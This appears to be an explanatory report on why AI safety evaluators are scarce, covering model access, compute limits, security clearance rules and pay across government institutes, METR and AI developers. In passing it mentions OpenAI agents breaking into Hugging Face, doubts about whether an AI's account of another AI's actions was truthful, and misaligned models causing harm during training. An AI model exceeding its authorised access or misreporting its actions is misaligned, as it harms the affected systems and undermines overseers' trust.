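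The same UK AISI advert also required experience of applying biosecurity principles to new technologies, an ability to brief senior officials, and willingness to spend at least three days a week in the institute's London office. If only a tenth of the 100 fluent virologists had worked on biosecurity risk, ten candidates would remain, even without the other conditions. For this post, virologists with biosecurity experience may be harder to find than virologists who know machine learning.

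### When access and computing power run out first

Some evaluators think that a lack of people is not the main constraint. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days to study a model before its release, when they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit kept them from finishing large or thorough evaluations in time. Some bigger tests also used so much computing power that they had become too expensive to build.

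A usage limit can make extra staff useless. Ten attempts at each of UK AISI's 95 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 47.5 billion tokens. At an illustrative limit of one million tokens a minute, the runs would take 33 days. At 40 million a minute, they would take about 20 hours. Hiring more virologists or penetration testers would not shorten the wait, though someone good at elicitation might choose a smaller set of runs that answered the same question.

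Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because developers choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models. Testers "have to stay on their good side", so they can't demand more time or a higher limit. Europe's Code of Practice partly addresses this by calling for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access (Fortune, January 2026), but free access doesn't guarantee enough time or capacity.

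METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows what a few people can do once a developer raises their AI usage limits. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a small team facing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board. METR had AI do much of the reading. It had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher limit, which rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The analysis cost about $400,000 in usage credits, less than the top salary METR was offering for one recruit.

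Computing power replaced a great deal of human labour there, which suggests that staff numbers matter less than Barnes's complaint implies. But the investigators also worried about whether the AI's account of what the other AI had done was truthful. Someone had to check that account, which takes the kind of person METR says it can't find enough of.

Outsiders with better access can't always report what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on unusually close access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but more staff would not have let it publish the removed evidence.

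Barnes and Chan may both be right, because Chan was explaining why the test of a particular model falls short, while Barnes was explaining why METR can't take on more work. Which limit comes first also changes as developers grant more access. Irwin reports that in October 2026 six METR staff were due to receive employee-like access, about a sixth of the 35 people METR had in August. If other developers made similar offers, METR would soon run out of people to send. Following Chiodo's advice would use up staff even faster. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need to talk to the people who built the model.

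Short testing windows are one reason to want evaluators with both skills. With six weeks instead of three days, a virologist and an engineer can find a misunderstanding and rerun the test, and a good pair may do as well as one person with both skills. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage. Testing that early would give evaluators much more time with each model. It would probably make dual skills less essential but create more work for evaluators of every kind.

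## Security clearance and nationality rules

Some of an evaluator's work depends on information that governments share only with people they have vetted. A biologist who learns to test language models may still be unable to get a security clearance, because that depends on citizenship, past addresses, finances and an employer willing to sponsor the application.

### Why some tests need secret information

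Evaluators want to know where real weapons programmes got stuck, because a model's help would matter most at those steps. Some of this history is public. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the 1990s to make weapons from botulinum and anthrax. The group had fewer than two dozen technical members and completed many of the steps before it failed. Evaluators writing test questions would want to know much more about what went wrong. Governments have fuller records from intelligence work and their own former weapons programmes, but keep much of this classified.

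Hacking tests can also require classified knowledge of current methods. When CAISI advertised for a hacking specialist in 2026, the job included comparing models' abilities with the tactics of real adversaries and checking that the tests used realistic targets. The post required "immediate access to classified intelligence". A tester without that access can still build a realistic company network, but has to guess which methods foreign intelligence services now use and which of them a model would make easier.

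Test results can also be secret even when the test is fairly ordinary, because a detailed report of what a model can do would show an attacker what to ask it for. In June 2026 President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without seeing the test. The White House finalised its framework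 for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Nuclear weapons

American secrecy law is strictest about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept with a revised definition. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. The government has applied this rule to private citizens. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked without access to secrets.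 It dropped the case after others published similar information.

The rules on Restricted Data make ordinary testing methods hard to use. If a model worked out a correct detail of a weapon's design, the transcript could contain Restricted Data even if nobody had typed anything secret. An evaluator without clearance also could not check whether the detail was correct.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, therefore does the testing itself. It began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the two organisations began to build a safeguard together. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear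 safeguards for AI*, NNSA listed signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed NNSA to share it with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier, a program that flags suspicious requests as they arrive.

Neither side needed anyone with both skills, because NNSA's experts didn't have to build a classifier and Anthropic's engineers didn't have to learn how a bomb works. The engineers could measure how well the classifier matched the list, but only people with clearance could judge whether the list covered the right things. The method works better for building a safeguard than for measuring how much a model knows. That measurement requires someone to keep rephrasing and repeating the secret questions, and that person needs both a clearance and some skill at elicitation.

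Computers that process secret material also need approval. On 30 June, NNSA (2026) announced a system built with Amazon Web Services, the first cloud system authorised across the agency to process Secret Restricted Data. Projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, will use it first. Long tests of a frontier model can use tens of millions of tokens per attempt, so evaluators who want to run them on secret material need a system like this.

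### British vetting, level by level

Everyone who works for the British government first passes a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. This check is not a security clearance, and the main clearances come after it. The table takes access, checks and review periods from the UK government's *National security vetting*, and residence periods from the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page and job adverts.

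| Clearance | Access | Main additional checks | Usual UK residence | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites, public figures at risk | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, records of the Security Service (MI5) | At least 2 years | 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The same, plus credit and financial history | At least 2 years on the careers page, 5 in job adverts | 10 years |
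| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | The same, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | About 10 years | 7 years |

The financial review for Developed Vetting also covers a spouse's or partner's finances. Each employer decides which level a post needs and may review a clearance early. Residence matters because investigators need records to check, and they can find fewer for years spent abroad.

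Britain publishes targets for vetting times but not the actual times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) gives the targets as 85% of Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) and Security Check (SC) cases within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days. The vetting agency finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, and only 15% of CTC and SC cases that September.

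The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Government Departments*, that the agency had consistently met its targets since April 2024. When other members of Parliament asked for the average times and the longest waits, Jarvis (2025, *Vetting*; 2026, *Defence*) repeated that the agency was meeting its targets and declined to give details. If the targets haven't changed since 2023, most applicants for DV now wait about three months or less. But the agency reviews its targets regularly, so it may be meeting easier ones.

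### Who can work at UK AISI

For a virologist's job advertised until September 2026, UK AISI required the Security Check before appointment and Developed Vetting as well. It would sponsor candidates who didn't already have a clearance. A virologist could therefore start on SECRET material while investigators carried out the longer checks for Developed Vetting. Keeping the job depended on passing those checks, so a scientist who gave up a university post could lose the new one for reasons unrelated to virology.

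UK AISI did not reserve this post for British citizens, but its application form asked whether candidates held British, American, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand citizenship. These countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement, so the institute may find it easier to grant their citizens security clearance.

The AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* post, on the same team, is open only to UK nationals, including people with a second nationality. It involves building the shared platform on which the researchers run AI agents and biological models, and requires SC and possibly DV, but no biology. The engineer faces a stricter rule than the virologist, who helps decide what to test, most likely because an engineer who maintains the platform can see every project that runs on it. The government's guidance requires SC for people who could put together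 "a comprehensive picture" of a secret plan, even if their own post doesn't involve secret documents.

Most of the institute's technical posts are more open. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, and some posts need no vetting. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's ordinary nationality requirements, which are tighter. Someone from India or Brazil who is good at elicitation could therefore join UK AISI and work on many of its tests, but couldn't take the engineering post in the chemical and biological team.

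The rules can be stricter still outside the civil service. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for an engineer to build and test AI-enabled hacking techniques. Applicants had to be eligible for DV and to state their nationality at birth and the town where they were born. The institute warned that a former nationality, foreign connections or place of birth could disqualify them. It asked for experience in offensive security and working familiarity with modern AI, but not deep knowledge of machine learning, so many penetration testers who could pass the vetting could have qualified.

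### American clearances and how long they take

The specialist CAISI wanted had to have a TS/SCI (Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information) clearance. The government divides this intelligence into compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance can see only those an agency has admitted them to. Applicants normally have to be US citizens.

American waiting times are longer than the British targets, and several sets of figures exist.

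| Applicants | Time from start to decision | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk federal posts, including Top Secret | 148 days (target 75) | The fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 |
| Defense contractors, Top Secret | 243 days | Average of all cases, reported in September 2026 |
| Defense contractors, Secret | 197 days | Average of all cases, reported in September 2026 |
| Staff of intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months | The agencies' own average |

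The first figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, the federal body that oversees vetting. It is a clear improvement on the 220 days of summer 2025. The contractors' times come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Part of the gap between the two exists only because the older counting method left out the slowest tenth of cases. For contractors, the slowest stage is adjudication, in which officials decide on a completed investigation. It takes 126 of the 243 days, compared with 97 for the investigation. The last figure comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, which adds that applicants can start the process only after a conditional job offer and that an existing clearance may not speed it up.

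None of these numbers is very precise. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a trade blog's guide to the main vetting agency, reports that federal auditors examined agencies' data on vetting times in December 2025 and found 86% of it inaccurate. A third of the wrong figures were off by more than 20%.

The average contractor waits roughly eight months for a Top Secret clearance. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple during the wait. A new recruit might help write a test but see its results only after a stronger model had made the test obsolete.

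Agencies can shorten the wait by letting people start on a preliminary decision based on fingerprints, forms and a few quick checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80% of vetted workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. For high-risk posts, the preliminary decision took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. Starting early helps evaluators whose work is mostly unclassified much more than those hired to read intelligence reports.

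Waiting probably also drives some people away. The Council writes that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of the vetting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks and competes for the same hackers, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

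CAISI avoided the wait by accepting only people who already held the clearance. Some agencies can take over an existing clearance quickly, in about two days within the Pentagon, according to the Council. But the requirement leaves far fewer candidates, because people get TS/SCI through the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a contractor that serves them. A tester who had spent ten years breaking into banks' networks at their request could not apply, nor could an academic who had published attacks on widely used software.

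### How a private evaluator gets its staff cleared

People can't apply for a clearance themselves. A federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for companies that want federal contracts. A non-profit that wants cleared staff therefore needs a government customer whose work requires access to classified information. It also needs a facility clearance, which covers the organisation itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates whether foreign owners or funders could influence the organisation, and may require changes to limit that influence.

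DCSA's goals for the end of September 2027 are to finish this vetting within 14 days of receiving a complete application in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest, and to complete any required changes in 45 days on average. DCSA may miss these goals. Even if it meets them, the organisation's staff would still have to wait for their own clearances. At the current contractor average, a non-profit that won its first classified contract in January would have its first Top Secret evaluator in about September or October.

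Evaluators can do a great deal without a security clearance. Developers' unreleased models are commercial secrets, so METR and SecureBio need only an agreement with the company to test them. But evaluators without clearance can't read the government's account of who might attack and how, take part in the NSA's classified benchmarking, or use classified results to check whether their own tests measure the right things. An official with clearance could read an unclassified test and advise on whether it was worth running, but might not be allowed to explain the advice.

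Sponsorship also gives an independent evaluator a reason not to annoy the agency it relies on for clearances, just as testers already try to stay on good terms with developers. A non-profit with foreign donors might have to restructure or turn money away.

### How many people the rules remove

Many machine learning researchers have moved abroad to study or work, so a nationality rule can exclude many qualified people. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of qualified people are foreign nationals, and that a quarter of the remaining citizens have lived abroad too recently to meet a ten-year residence rule. An employer bound by both rules can consider 60% × 75%, or 45%, of qualified people. With the same residence assumption, it can consider 60% if the foreign share is 20%, and 30% if the foreign share is 60%.

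A country with thousands of people who can run rigorous elicitation could rule out half or two-thirds of them and still have plenty of candidates for a few reserved engineering posts. The same loss matters far more when an employer insists on one person with both skills. If only 50 such people exist, the harshest of these cases leaves 15, and some of those may not want the job.

Residence rules can also exclude people who meet nationality rules. A British engineer who has spent the past six years at an AI company in California can apply for a post reserved for UK nationals but would normally fall short of the residence periods for both SC and DV. The Alan Turing Institute, however, typically counts residence in any NATO country. A foreign researcher who moves to Britain at 23 for a four-year doctorate in machine learning finishes at 27, a year short of the five years of residence that UK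 AISI's adverts normally expect for SC, and reaches ten years only at 33. By then, AI companies would have been trying to hire that person for years.

Clearance rules do the least harm where people with the needed skill often already have a clearance. Armed forces and intelligence agencies both train and clear hackers, so CAISI could require both the skill and the clearance and reasonably hope for applicants. No comparable employer clears large numbers of people who know how to get the best out of a language model. Virologists probably fall in between, since some have worked in defence laboratories, but UK AISI treated an existing clearance as a bonus for its virologist, not a requirement. Clearance rules therefore most hinder hiring for the machine-learning half of the work, where people are also the most mobile and in greatest demand.

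### Leaving the secrets to cleared partners

An institute doesn't have to clear all its evaluators if other agencies can do the classified work. In November 2024 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce for this purpose. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Each member contributes specialists and technical facilities, and together they develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

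When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory joined as one of the ten laboratories, it presented the taskforce as a way for AI safety experts to evaluate models before their release (PNNL, 2024). The centre's agreements with developers now provide for such evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across government take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards.

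Much of the most useful work also involves no secret information. Virologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test without any stated need for clearance, and the novice trial used harmless materials. UK AISI published how its hardest hacking range worked and how the models got through it, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design. Even government users don't always need a test to be secret. FedScoop reported that the government chose the subject of DualChem, which Scale AI published to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry.

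In each of these cases, people with access to secrets could influence an open test at the beginning, by choosing its subject or checking its design. The arrangement works less well at the end, when somebody has to interpret a strange answer. If a model replies vaguely to a classified question about a pathogen, a biologist with clearance may mistake a refusal for ignorance, and an engineer who could tell the difference isn't allowed to read the transcript. If they were free to discuss it, they could settle the matter in a few minutes. Under these rules, the biologist would have to notice the problem alone or describe it without revealing the question.

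One cleared engineer on each team would solve most of this, and UK AISI's reserved post may be partly an attempt to hire one. A cleared biologist could also learn enough elicitation to recognise a refusal, which takes less time than training a virologist and requires no new vetting. Secret testing needs people who can work in both fields more than open testing does, but it has fewer people to choose from.

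The American arrangement also depends on CAISSI being strong enough to coordinate the agencies. CSIS wanted CAISSI to lead tests of biological design tools, which are AI models that design proteins or DNA, with the taskforce's support. It warned that proposed budget cuts threatened CAISSI's work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) described CAISSI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The partner agencies have far more cleared specialists than CAISSI, but they rely on it for the agreements that give them access to models before release.

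## Pay and the competition for staff

An evaluator who has passed vetting for a government post can usually earn far more at a company that builds AI models. These companies also want people who know both machine learning and a dangerous field, and they pay the most for them.

### What employers advertise

Many of the developers' safety jobs involve policing how people use a model. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse in fields such as explosives, nuclear weapons and cybercrime, with pay in the mid to upper $200,000s. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) fits that description. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) lists a higher top salary for someone to review accounts flagged for hacking and decide what to do about them.

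Other posts are for researchers who build tests and safeguards. They include Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. At METR, an independent evaluator, the *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs models on tasks, checks the results and explains them to outsiders.

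| Employer | Post | Advert | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Virologist | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$196,000) |
| CAISI | Evaluator of biological AI models | 2025–26 | About $120,000–$197,000 |
| METR | Running evaluations | August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Anthropic | Chemicals and explosives analyst | July 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic | Hacking analyst | July 2026 | $285,000–$330,000 |
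| Anthropic | Biological safety scientist | April 2026 | $300,000–$320,000 |
| Anthropic | Hacking researcher | March 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Safeguards researcher | August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical risks researcher | August 2026 | $310,000–$460,000, plus equity |

The dollar figures for UK AISI assume $1.35 to the pound. The exchange rate makes little difference to the comparison, since the institute's top salary would be about $181,000 at $1.25 and $210,000 at $1.45. The table gives advertised salary ranges, and employers don't publish what they actually pay. In July, Axios reported a range of $295,000 to $445,000 for OpenAI's biology post, so the range either rose over the summer or differed between adverts.

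Ordinary jobs in these fields pay much less. According to federal wage statistics, the median microbiologist in the United States earned about $87,000 in 2024, and the median information security analyst, whose work is close to a penetration tester's, earned about $125,000. Even Anthropic's lowest advertised pay, $245,000, is nearly three times the microbiologist's and almost twice the analyst's.

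### How UK AISI gets around civil service pay

British civil servants are paid by grade, and the ordinary salaries would be too low to attract AI researchers. The UK AI Security Institute therefore adds a technical allowance to base salary. Its careers page describes the allowance as part of normal pay, which staff can spend as they like. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions, but nothing on the allowance.

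| Level | Base | Allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

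The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary, and the base alone is similar to pay in the rest of the civil service. The institute pays pension contributions only on the base, so promotion from level 6 to level 7, which raises only the allowance, does not increase them. If the institute paid the same percentage on the whole salary, someone at level 7 would receive about £20,400 more in pension contributions each year.

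These bands come from the advert for the virologist job. UK AISI puts the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff, saying the work requires deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety. In practice, it pays a virologist who has not yet learned much about AI on a scale meant for AI specialists.

### The federal pay scale

The American centre has less flexibility on pay. While it was still called CAISI, it advertised for someone to evaluate biological AI models, which design proteins or interpret genetic sequences. The job was at pay bands ZP-IV and ZP-V, NIST's equivalents of the upper ordinary federal grades. In the Washington area in 2026, these bands ran from roughly $120,000 to about $197,000, the limit on ordinary federal salaries. UK AISI's top salary is almost the same in dollars.

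CAISI's advert for this post required both kinds of skill, unlike its hacking advert. Applicants needed a year of specialised experience that included researching biological AI models, adapting or evaluating them, and understanding their implications for biosecurity. For the higher pay band, the centre wanted recognised leaders in the field, such as people who had written a widely used benchmark. A degree could not substitute for the experience. Someone who met that standard could probably also have applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, where the lowest advertised salary for a biology researcher was more than $100,000 above the federal limit.

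The centre's budget is also small. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One person on METR's top salary would use up a twentieth of the centre's budget. If all 35 of METR's staff earned the midpoint of its advertised range, its payroll would be about $13.8 million.

### Why training raises the price of the person trained

Teaching a biologist machine learning makes them more useful to the employer that trained them, but also to every other employer that wants both skills. Economists call this general training. An employer that pays for it then has to bid against the others to keep the biologist, so each employer has a reason to let somebody else do the training.

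A virologist at UK AISI might earn £90,000, the middle of level 4. After two years working beside machine-learning researchers, this person could design an agent task, recognise a refusal and run a careful set of repeated attempts. OpenAI's advertised range for a biological risks researcher starts at $310,000, or about £230,000. To match even the bottom of that range, UK AISI would have to pay more than two and a half times the virologist's salary, and nearly 60% more than the highest salary it advertises.

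Not everyone will get such an offer, and some who do will turn it down. If each trainee costs C and a share q of them leaves as soon as the training is over, the cost of each evaluator the employer keeps is:

C ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose the only cost of training is one year's salary of £90,000. If a quarter of trainees leave, an institute has spent £120,000 for each one who stays. That rises to £180,000 if half leave and £360,000 if three-quarters leave. The institute can tolerate losing a quarter of its trainees, but if it loses three-quarters, it would do better to hire trained people, even at the salaries AI developers pay.

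Evaluators who leave government for an AI developer can still use their skills there. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* leads tests of biological risk and helps design the test plans, which is close to what UK AISI's virologist does. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* works on the team that measures and limits the dangerous abilities of the company's models. But a government that trained someone who then took one of these jobs would have paid to strengthen OpenAI's own checks, while the government's independent testing of OpenAI's models got weaker.

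The adverts suggest, however, that more of the pay rise comes from the choice of employer than from the training. A microbiologist who went from the median American salary to OpenAI's $310,000 would gain about $223,000 a year. Anthropic's chemicals and explosives analyst, who mainly enforces the company's usage rules, starts at $245,000. Around 70% of the gain therefore seems to come from working for an AI company, even without doing machine-learning research. The comparison is rough because the analyst's field is chemistry, and because the median covers microbiologists of every level across the country, while the analyst works in Washington and probably has years of relevant experience.

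Anthropic's two hacking jobs allow a closer comparison. The analyst must know offensive techniques, be able to use a data language or Python, and have experience writing prompts. For the research post, the company looks for deep security expertise and experience of research on AI agents. Anyone with both is close to being a dual-skilled evaluator, since the duties include drawing out a model's hacking abilities in realistic scenarios. The research post pays $35,000 more at the bottom of the ranges and $520,000 more at the top. Much of the difference at the top reflects seniority, because the most senior recruits decide what the team should study. Even so, no other salary in the table is close to the top of the research post's range, which is the best available sign of what the market will pay for both kinds of expertise.

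### Shares and pensions

Salary figures don't include equity, the shares or rights to shares that companies give their staff. OpenAI's two adverts offer equity on top of salary. METR has no shares to give, but its president, Chris Painter, said its salaries were close to those at the companies, according to 金融界.

The salaries support Painter's claim. METR's range tops out at $503,000, compared with $460,000 for a biological risks researcher at OpenAI. If OpenAI's researcher also received shares worth $200,000 a year, an invented figure, total pay at the top of OpenAI's range would be $660,000. Outsiders can't reliably estimate what the shares are worth because the size of the grants is private and their value depends on how investors price the company when the employee is able to sell.

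Equity also discourages people from leaving. Staff usually receive shares in instalments, a process called vesting, and someone who leaves early forfeits whatever hasn't vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, left two months before his first instalment was due. If that instalment had been worth $200,000, two more months of work would have earned him $100,000 a month on top of his salary. Coxon said he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

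His remark also explains why METR could not copy the companies' pay. An evaluator who held shares in a developer would gain from a favourable report on its models. METR accepts free computing power from frontier developers but doesn't take money from them or their employees.

Pensions narrow the gap a little. Counting the employer's contribution, a person at UK AISI's level 7 receives about £166,600 a year, or $225,000. According to its careers page, METR matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary, which comes to $22,880 at the bottom of its salary range. American limits on retirement saving keep the match from growing in proportion to salary at the top of the range. UK AISI contributes a larger share of salary, but neither contribution changes where a person would earn most.

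### People who changed sides

Staff have moved in both directions between government and companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards, though she was a policy specialist and did not run tests. The AI Security Institute now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Axios concluded in July that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government". Its evidence was mainly the number and pay of the companies' openings, which is better evidence of demand than of where people go.

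Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and soon announced a move to METR. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence safety team at about the same time and also announced a move there. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) treated the two moves as part of a wider run of departures that also included Coxon's.

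Benton's reasons for leaving Anthropic had little to do with pay. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton doubted that governments would act "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and hoped that METR could show that independent checks are possible. Benton added that many former colleagues feel trapped, because less careful people may replace them if they stop, and they may take part in doing great harm if they carry on.

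Engels had more lucrative choices. According to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese report on Engels' announcement, Engels enjoyed working at Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before choosing METR. Engels thought the chance that AI would do enormous harm within five years was alarmingly high, and planned to study at METR why attempts to align models fail and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

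These cases show that some people will accept a worse financial deal to work as evaluators. But two people are only about 6% of a staff of 35, and people who post publicly about resigning are probably more strongly motivated than most. Both are machine-learning researchers, so they help METR, whose work centres on AI systems that improve themselves or escape control, but they don't ease the shortage of virologists and penetration testers among evaluators.

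### Conditions that a salary leaves out

Evaluators need access to the models, and until recently a job at a developer was by far the surest way to get it. That advantage is shrinking. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and in October it gave six METR staff company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). UK AISI offers its staff plenty of computing power and early access to several companies' unreleased models, while few people at any one developer would see its rivals' models before release.

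Independent evaluators have some other advantages. American non-profits such as METR can often sponsor H-1B visas, the main work visa for specialists, outside the annual limit that restricts most companies. METR says it can probably do so for its evaluation post. This helps with recruitment because some of the best candidates are foreigners, whom many government posts exclude. UK AISI promises staff chances to publish and the freedom to pursue research without pressure to support a product, but the virologist it hires has to live in Britain.

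Jobs at developers have drawbacks too. Anthropic warns would-be analysts that they may see violent or disturbing material and have to handle urgent cases at weekends. Its hacking researchers must move to San Francisco before they start.

The American centre offered less security than any of these. Its biology post was a temporary appointment that it could extend to at most four years. The recruit might also have to serve a trial year, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. Good work would not guarantee that, because the agency could also weigh its own needs and the efficiency of the government. The recruit would have to file a confidential financial disclosure every year, which would be awkward for someone who came from an AI company and held shares in it.

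### A year of instability at the American centre

Anyone who applied to the centre in 2026 also couldn't be sure who would lead it. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. Other staff have left too.

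In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt is a serious drawback for scientists, because a recruit who cannot publish would find it harder to build the record that the next employer will look for. The centre itself judged applicants for its senior biology post partly on their record of highly cited publications.

The centre's informal reporting line to the White House also raised doubts about its independence. Critics feared that politics would influence the findings, or that officials would tone them down to please the industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The two former officials who described the arrangement to the Associated Press spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Even if the findings are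 unaffected, these doubts may lead researchers who want to be neutral testers to work elsewhere.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is some evidence that developers value a competent government tester, even though they hire from the same small group of people.

### Whether higher pay would fix the shortage

METR has already tried raising its pay. In 2024 it advertised a research scientist's job at $158,000 to $365,000. By the end of 2025, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $250,000 to $450,000, plus $21,000 for referring a successful candidate. In March 2026 METR said it might pay very experienced researchers much more. The evaluation job advertised in August went up to $503,000. Over about two years the top of the range rose by 38% and the bottom by 81%, but METR's leaders still said they were short of people rather than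 money.

This is good evidence that a high salary isn't enough, but weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter. The jobs in the adverts differ somewhat, and demand rose over the same two years, so METR might have had far fewer staff without the increases. METR still offered no equity, and its top advertised pay was well below the $850,000 that Anthropic advertised for its hacking researchers. METR's evaluation advert lists software engineering, speed and attention to detail as the required skills and doesn't mention biology or hacking, so METR's trouble hiring shows how hard it is to fill the machine-learning half of the work at half a million dollars. An employer looking for a virologist who could do the same work would have even fewer candidates.

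Companies with more money than METR also have trouble keeping people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the well-funded start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left in July, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. Weng then rejoined OpenAI, according to The Information. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. The co-founders build models and can choose almost any employer, so their departures are weak evidence of what a biologist earning $90,000 would do, but machine-learning evaluators face some of the same temptations.

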